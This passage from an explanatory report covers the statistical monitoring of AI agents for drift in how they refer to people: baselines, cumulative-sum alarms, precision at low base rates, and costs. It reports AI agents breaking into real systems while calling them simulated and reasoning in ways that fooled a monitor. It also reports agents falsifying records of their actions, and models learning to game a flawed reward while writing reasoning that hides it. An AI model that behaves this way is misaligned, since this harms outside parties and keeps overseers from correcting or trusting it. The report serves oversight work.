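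The denial also became stronger after the decision. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to the plan, it acknowledged the possibility in up to 88% of answers. By its 250th action, it did so in about 15%. This resembles the experiment in which people rated a stranger as less human after imagining that they would hurt him for money. In both cases, the change in view may have served to excuse an act already under consideration.

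If the wording was only an excuse, correcting it might not change what the model did. Anthropic's experiments gave mixed results. In replays from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, stronger signs that the situation was real raised the share in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside its test environment about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the target was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the software by its original route, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

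The internal research model responded much more to the wording of its own reasoning. Anthropic replayed the moment when the model had recognised a real company, this time inserting a sentence into its reasoning that described the environment as either real or simulated. The model backed off in every replay with the "real" sentence and in none with the "simulated" one. For this model, at least, the wording directly affected its conduct, and an old note might do the same when an agent rereads it.

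Talk of simulation can also mislead the monitor. One of Anthropic's monitors, based on a Claude model, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read Mythos 5's reasoning, because that reasoning led it to conclude that nobody was at risk. Without the reasoning, it flagged about half. An overseer should therefore check any claim that a situation is simulated.

An alarm for agents calling their surroundings simulated would have missed much of the harm. Opus 4.7 described its target as real, and the early version of Opus 4.6 never called its surroundings simulated. An OpenAI agent wrote of a "massive real HF security breach".

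False alarms would be most common in testing and training, where agents often work in simulations. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning episodes, the model excused reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour by saying, correctly, that a website or application was simulated. Anthropic suggests that this kind of training may lead models to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure.

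During real work, an overseer can check the claim more easily than most of the wording discussed so far. The retailer may not be able to tell whether "a source of friction" means Maria or her bank, but it knows that Maria is a real customer. If the agent writes, "Probably a test customer, so closing the case harms nobody," the retailer can check the note against its customer records and stop the agent before it closes the case.

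## Setting an alarm: change detection, false alarms and cost

If a retailer's AI agent calls a real customer a test case in a note, the retailer can look the customer up. Most changes in wording are harder to check, because the notes get colder over several weeks and no single note proves anything. To treat such a change as a warning, an overseer needs a record of how the agent normally writes and a rule for when a departure from it deserves investigation.

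### The baseline

The baseline should come from the agent's own record, not from agents in general, as the steady negative talk on Moltbook suggests. Here, an agent means one combination of model version, instructions, tools and accumulated memory. A retailer that switches to a new model therefore needs a new baseline, even if the new agent keeps the old one's notes.

The overseer can use the measure described earlier, which is the share of the agent's references to people that use each kind of wording. For example, eight cases of obstacle framing among 200 references in a week give a rate of 4%.

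The tasks also have to be comparable. Suppose the agent's rate is 2% when it answers delivery questions and 10% when it handles refund disputes. In October, delivery questions make up three-quarters of its references to people, so the overall rate is 4%. In December, disputes make up three-quarters and the overall rate is 8%, although the agent writes about each kind of case exactly as before. The overseer can avoid mistaking this rise for drift by tracking the two kinds of task separately.

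A short baseline is unreliable. A rate of 4% measured from one week of 200 references has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the true rate could easily be 3% or 5%. Eight such weeks reduce the standard error to about half a point.

Ordinary work never repeats exactly, so the overseer should also give the agent the same set of invented cases every week. One case might involve a bank that has delayed a customer's refund for five weeks. The agent writes its notes and decides what to do, and the overseer scores the notes and the decision. The cases should use the agent's normal tools and file formats.

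The overseer should run these cases on copies of the agent, so the agent doesn't remember last week's test. One copy should have the agent's current notes and another should have none. If only the copy with notes refers to humans more coldly than before, the cause is probably in the notes. If both do, someone has probably changed the model or its instructions.

A baseline can also go out of date. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a fixed baseline may be inadequate for agents that learn or face changing inputs. But a baseline that moves automatically can hide slow drift. Suppose an agent's rate of obstacle framing rises by half a percentage point a month, and the overseer resets the baseline each month to the previous month's rate. The rate will go from 4% to 10% in a year without ever being more than half a point above the baseline. It is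 safer to reset the baseline only after finding an innocent reason for a change.

### The cumulative-sum rule

The simplest alarm goes off when one week's rate passes a limit. However, a limit high enough to ignore an ordinary bad week will also ignore a small rise that lasts for months. In 1954, the statistician E. S. Page published a rule for quality control that adds up small excesses over time:

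S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − m − k)

Here x(t) is the rate in week t, m is the baseline and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The sum S starts at 0. Each week, S rises by the amount the rate exceeds m + k, or falls by the shortfall. S can't fall below 0, so a long run of weeks with low rates doesn't cancel out a later rise. The alarm goes off when S exceeds a threshold, h.

In this invented example, m is 4%, k is 1 point and h is 5 points.

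| Week | Rate of obstacle framing | Added to S | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 5% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 7% | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 8% | 3 | 5 |
| 5 | 9% | 4 | 9 |

S reaches 5 in week four but doesn't exceed it until week five, when the alarm goes off. An alarm that required a single week at 10% would not have gone off by then.

The allowance k determines how large a lasting rise must be for the alarm to detect it reliably. If the rate jumps to 7% and stays there, S gains 2 points a week and the alarm goes off in the third week. A lasting rise to 6% takes six weeks to set off the alarm. A lasting rise to 5% adds nothing to S on average, so only chance variation would set off the alarm.

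Raising h makes false alarms rarer but delays true ones. False alarms are also more common when there are fewer references each week, because the weekly rate varies more. Suppose the agent hasn't changed, and each reference independently has a 4% chance of using obstacle framing. The settings above would then produce a false alarm once in several years on average with 200 references a week, but about every five months with 50.

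A textbook chapter, *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, sets k at 0.5 standard deviations and h at 5, which gives an average of 465 observations between false alarms. With weekly readings, one agent would have a false alarm about every nine years, and 10,000 agents would have about 21 a week, or roughly half that if the overseer watches only for rises. The calculation assumes that each reading is independent of the last. If an agent rereads last week's notes before writing new ones, its readings are not independent, and false alarms could be more common.

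A single agent may not write enough for any such rule to work. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, tested the cumulative-sum rule and four other detectors on 100-turn conversations in which language models had to track quantities such as budgets and stock. When the models received the whole conversation, their accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within twenty turns. The detectors measured signs such as contradictions in a model's reasoning and differences between its repeated answers. None gave a reliable early warning across models, and the repeated answers became more alike as accuracy fell.

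Şenol set the thresholds using only conversations in which nothing changed, which limited false alarms. At those thresholds, a single conversation could reveal only very large drops, so Şenol recommends monitoring across many conversations. Pooling the notes of all the retailer's agents would help detect a model update that affected them all, but it would hide a change confined to one agent's memory. If one agent in 100 goes from 4% to 9%, the average rises by only 0.05 percentage points.

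The overseer also has to choose what to count before knowing what will change. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) warns that a monitor may have almost no chance of detecting a change that its measure doesn't match. A count of insults would not reveal that an agent had stopped mentioning customers. Running a separate rule for each of the seven classes in the coding scheme would cover more kinds of change but could produce up to seven times as many false alarms.

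### Innocent causes of a change

Even a real change in wording often has an innocent cause, such as a new model version. The retailer may not know about the new version, because a model's behaviour can shift while its public name stays the same (*Machine Psychometrics*, 2026). The new version may write in a different style. *You've Changed* (2025) gave language models a fixed set of prompts and compared features of their answers, such as length and the share of words in various psychological categories. These features distinguished the models, so an update alone could set off an alarm based on word counts.

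Finding out when a model changed can be cheap. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a test that compares the probabilities a model assigns to possible next tokens over time. Each test took only 28 tokens of input and 20 of output. The researchers sent hourly requests to 189 model services from 10 providers for more than four months. When they asked some providers about suspected changes, none confirmed one, but Nebius AI said it made changes regularly. A retailer could run the same test if its provider discloses these probabilities.

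The table gives invented examples of other innocent causes.

| Cause | Example | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| New instructions | After a privacy review, the agent gives every customer a ticket number | Run the same cases with the old and new instructions |
| Different tasks | Refund disputes replace delivery questions in December | Compare rates within each kind of task |
| Quotation | The agent copies a complaint that "your staff are useless robots" | Record whose words they are |
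| Fiction or role-play | The marketing team asks for a villain's speech for a Halloween advert | Find the request that led to the text |
| Professional jargon | "Reduce customer friction at checkout" | Ask someone in the trade what the term means |
| True statement about human error | "Customer gave the wrong account number" | See whether the agent uses it to solve the problem |

In online retail, "friction" commonly means anything that slows a customer down, so the note's description of Maria as "a source of friction" might be clumsy jargon.

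An overseer who ignores everything an agent presents as fiction gives it an easy excuse. Claude models broke into real systems while describing them as part of a simulation. The request that prompted a text is better evidence of whether it is fiction than the agent's own description.

True statements about human error are probably the hardest to handle. People sometimes give wrong account numbers, and an agent that avoided mentioning this would do its job worse. A confusing new form could also double the number of these mistakes in a week. The overseer should count a true statement only when the agent uses it as a reason to treat someone worse, as in "She always gets the details wrong, so don't bother asking."

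### When drift is rare

If few agents drift, most alarms will be false even when the monitor is fairly accurate. Suppose an overseer checks 10,000 runs and 1 in 1,000 is drifting. The monitor detects 60% of the drifting runs and wrongly flags 2% of the others. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for this kind of monitor.

Ten of the runs are drifting, and the monitor flags six. It also flags about 200 of the other 9,990. Its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is therefore 6 ÷ 206, or about 3%. In general,

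precision = bd ÷ (bd + (1 − b)f)

where b is the base rate, d is the detection rate and f is the false-positive rate.

The overseer could then run a second check on the flagged runs. Suppose this check detects 90% of the drifting runs and wrongly flags 5% of the others.

| | Drifting runs flagged | Other runs flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check | 6 | About 200 | About 3% |
| Both checks | 5.4 | About 10 | About 35% |

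The second check removes most of the false alarms, but the two checks together still miss nearly half of the drifting runs.

This improvement requires the two checks to make different mistakes. If both use the same notes and misclassify the same jargon, the second might confirm half the false alarms instead of 5%, and precision would be only about 5%. Tests of how the agent treats customers would be more independent of the first check, and a score from the model's activations might be too.

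Precision also depends heavily on how common drift is. If 1 run in 100 were drifting, the first check alone would have a precision of about 23%. If 1 in 1,000 were, its false-positive rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.06% for precision to reach 50%.

The same problem affects detectors of hijacked agents, meaning agents that follow instructions an attacker has planted in material such as a web page. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) examined 11 evaluations of detectors for compromised or abnormal agents. Attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, probably far more than a company would see in practice.

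One detector ranked a hijacked session above an innocent one about 88% of the time. If 2% of sessions contained attacks, only 7.6% of its alarms would be correct, or about 12 false alarms for every true one. Its precision ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%, depending on the share of innocent sessions that resembled attacks. A retailer whose agents use a lot of jargon could see a similar drop in precision.

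Published error rates may not carry over to a new setting either. None of the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues trained on one benchmark did better than chance on another, although one was nearly perfect when trained and tested on the second. The retailer would need to measure its monitor's errors on its own agents.

The false alarm rate also depends on whether it is counted per step or per sequence. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines the risk of a false alarm as the chance of at least one alarm anywhere in a safe sequence, which can be much higher than the chance at each step. If a monitor wrongly flags 2% of notes and an agent writes 50 notes a week, the chance of at least one false flag that week is about 64%, assuming the errors are independent.

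False alarms tend to cluster in the same episodes, which slightly reduces the share of episodes flagged. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested a monitor that reads a model's activations for signs that an agent is about to leak information. Its threshold was set to flag a nominal 5% of calls. If the flags had been independent, about 69% of episodes would have contained at least one, but only 59% did. The paper concludes that an overseer who wants to halt whole episodes must set the threshold per episode.

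### What the monitoring costs

The agent has already written the text, but a person or a program still has to read it. The next table compares four ways to read 10,000 runs, each with about 5,000 tokens (3,750 words) of notes and reasoning. The prices are assumptions for illustration: $2 an hour for a graphics processor, $5 per million tokens for a large model, and $40 an hour for a reviewer who takes 15 minutes per run.

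| Reader | Work required | Illustrative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Word list | Minutes on an ordinary computer | Under $1 |
| Small classifier | Up to 19 hours on one graphics processor | Up to $40 |
| Large language model | 50 million tokens | $250 |
| Human reviewer | 2,500 hours | $100,000 |

The classifier estimate uses the speed that Cheng and colleagues reported for their masked-word measure. The figure for the large model covers only reading the text once, so the coding instructions and the labels it writes would add to it. The classifier also needs labelled examples, which take people time to prepare.

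False alarms can easily cost more than the automatic reading. Under the same assumptions, a reviewer would need about 51 hours to read the 206 runs flagged by the first check, which would cost about $2,060. If the overseer automated the second check, the reviewer would have only about 15 runs left to read, which would take less than four hours. Replacing a word list with a better but more expensive reader could therefore save money overall.

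Investigating a serious incident costs far more than routine monitoring. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 in API credits, which OpenAI provided for free, during six days of work on the Hugging Face incident. That is roughly $300 for each of about 1,300 transcripts, though some of the credits went on analysing the agents' messages. The transcripts were extremely long, and the researchers searched them repeatedly for different kinds of behaviour.

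Even with that budget, the results depended on how the researchers defined what they were looking for. The figure of at least 20% for agents interested in tampering with their transcripts came from a search that applied its criteria narrowly. Earlier searches with looser criteria, which also covered some other kinds of tampering, produced a figure of about 50%. The AI classifiers also missed several known cases in which agents falsified records of their actions.

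### Monitors that watch actions

An overseer can apply the cumulative-sum rule directly to the agent's actions. In the retailer's case, x(t) could be the share of refunds that the agent pays late. A rise in that share would matter whatever the agent had written, and the retailer wouldn't have to interpret any jargon.

OpenAI says the safeguards in its products would have detected the Hugging Face intrusion as unsafe. They were off during the tests, which aimed to measure the models' full abilities. One safeguard detects dangerous cybersecurity work. Because the assigned task was to break into software, this safeguard would presumably also have flagged agents that stayed within their tests, so flagging the intrusion would be weak evidence that it could identify the intruders.

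The evidence for another safeguard, auto-review, is more relevant. In auto-review, a second model checks actions that need special permission before the agent carries them out. In preliminary experiments, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every agent run that OpenAI tested. OpenAI doesn't say how many harmless actions auto-review would have flagged.

Hugging Face caught the intrusion by watching the agents' actions, without access to their reasoning. According to SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*, the company credited a system that looks for unusual behaviour in its infrastructure. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, three days before OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own side.

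But monitoring actions doesn't solve the base-rate problem. Abbasi and colleagues also tested AlignmentCheck, a published monitor that uses a language model to judge, from the user's request and the agent's actions, whether the latest action serves some other goal. With an open model as the judge, it ranked hijacked sessions above innocent ones 93% of the time. Yet under its standard decision rule, only 9.6% of its alarms would be correct if attacks occurred in 2% of sessions.

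Actions can also reveal a problem too late, since Maria has already waited by the time a delay appears in the refund log. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective than watching only its actions and outputs. That result concerns reasoning about misbehaviour in general, so it doesn't show that references to people would add anything. To find out, the retailer would have to run the comparison proposed earlier between a monitor given only the refund log and one also given the notes.

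### Training against the signal

Davies and Bearman warn that penalizing a model in training whenever the monitor flags its wording can remove that wording without changing the model's conduct.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that when developers reward a model only for its results, its reasoning is under no direct pressure to look good and may reveal an intention to misbehave. If developers also reward the style or content of the reasoning, the model can learn to write reasoning that earns the reward, whether or not it reflects how the model decides. Korbak and colleagues cite Baker and colleagues (2025) on this danger. They also warn that the pressure can be indirect, as when human raters see the reasoning and their preferences shape later training.

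In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained a model on hard maths problems whose scoring mistakenly gave full marks to any negative number. A monitor read the model's reasoning for signs that it was exploiting this flaw, and the model earned more reward if the monitor found none. The model learned to write reasoning that looked genuine and then give an answer that exploited the flaw. The researchers also found that models can begin to conceal their reasoning without any such pressure.

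The damage may be partly reversible. In the later study *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) started with a small model that they had trained to cheat on coding tasks while evading a monitor, which caught only 1.4% of its cheating. They then rewarded the model for reasoning that carried more information about its output, without using the monitor's verdicts. Afterwards, the monitor caught 37.4% of the cheating and wrongly flagged 3.9% of honest attempts. It still missed most of the cheating, but the researchers had deliberately started from a version of the model that concealed it well.

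Developers can also train against a model's reasoning by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that later models could partly inherit concealed thinking if a developer uses the affected models to start their training. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) adds that a badly chosen reward can make reasoning harder to monitor. A retailer that rents a model can't see how the developer trained it, so the retailer can't assume that friendly reasoning means a friendly disposition.

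The retailer's own instructions could have a similar effect. If the retailer tells the agent never to call customers a source of friction, the phrase will probably disappear, along with anything it might have revealed. The retailer may still have good reason to rewrite cold notes, because the agent rereads them, but it can keep the originals for the monitor.

### What to do when the alarm goes off

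An alarm with a precision of 3% can't justify retraining the agent or shutting it down, but it can justify checks that take little effort. Korbak and colleagues similarly argue that monitors with many false positives can still be useful if the response is easy to carry out, such as having the model try again.

The overseer should first check the records of changes to the model, instructions, templates and tasks. This takes a few minutes and could explain many alarms. If no recorded change fits the date of the detected shift, someone should read the flagged notes together with the full cases and the refund log.

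The next step is to test the agent's behavior. The overseer can give the same set of new refund cases to the current agent and a copy restored from before the change. The cases should be new because the weekly ones may have helped set off the alarm, and an unlucky result in those shouldn't count twice. A small sample could easily miss a real decline. If the old version pays 95% of valid refunds and the current one pays 85%, the overseer needs about 140 cases per version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. During the tests, the retailer could require a person to approve any decision to close or postpone a refund, which would protect Maria if the alarm is correct.

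The retailer can then review the agent's memory to find where the colder wording began and which later notes repeated it. If removing those notes makes the agent treat customers as well as before, the retailer can correct every file that contains them. If not, the retailer should return to an earlier model version or limit what the agent can do.

Agents that could cause severe harm need a faster response. Under a policy OpenAI adopted after the intrusion, its most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This response would be excessive for one cold note about a refund, but reasonable for an agent that may be breaking into another company's systems.

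An alarm only helps if someone acts on it. On June 27, two weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face, a security tool alerted OpenAI that something was scanning its research network. Staff traced the activity to the cybersecurity test and found that agents were using an improvised message board. The staff on call still advised that there was no need to stop the test.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents and investigate the most serious ones, including the "motives" behind them and how training and deployment produced those motives. The retailer could keep a simpler log of every alarm, its cause and the results of any tests. After a few hundred alarms, it would have a measured precision to replace the invented figure of 3%. To estimate how many drifting agents the monitor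 misses, the retailer would also have to test some agents that never set off an alarm. If only 1 in 1,000 agents is drifting, that could take thousands of tests.
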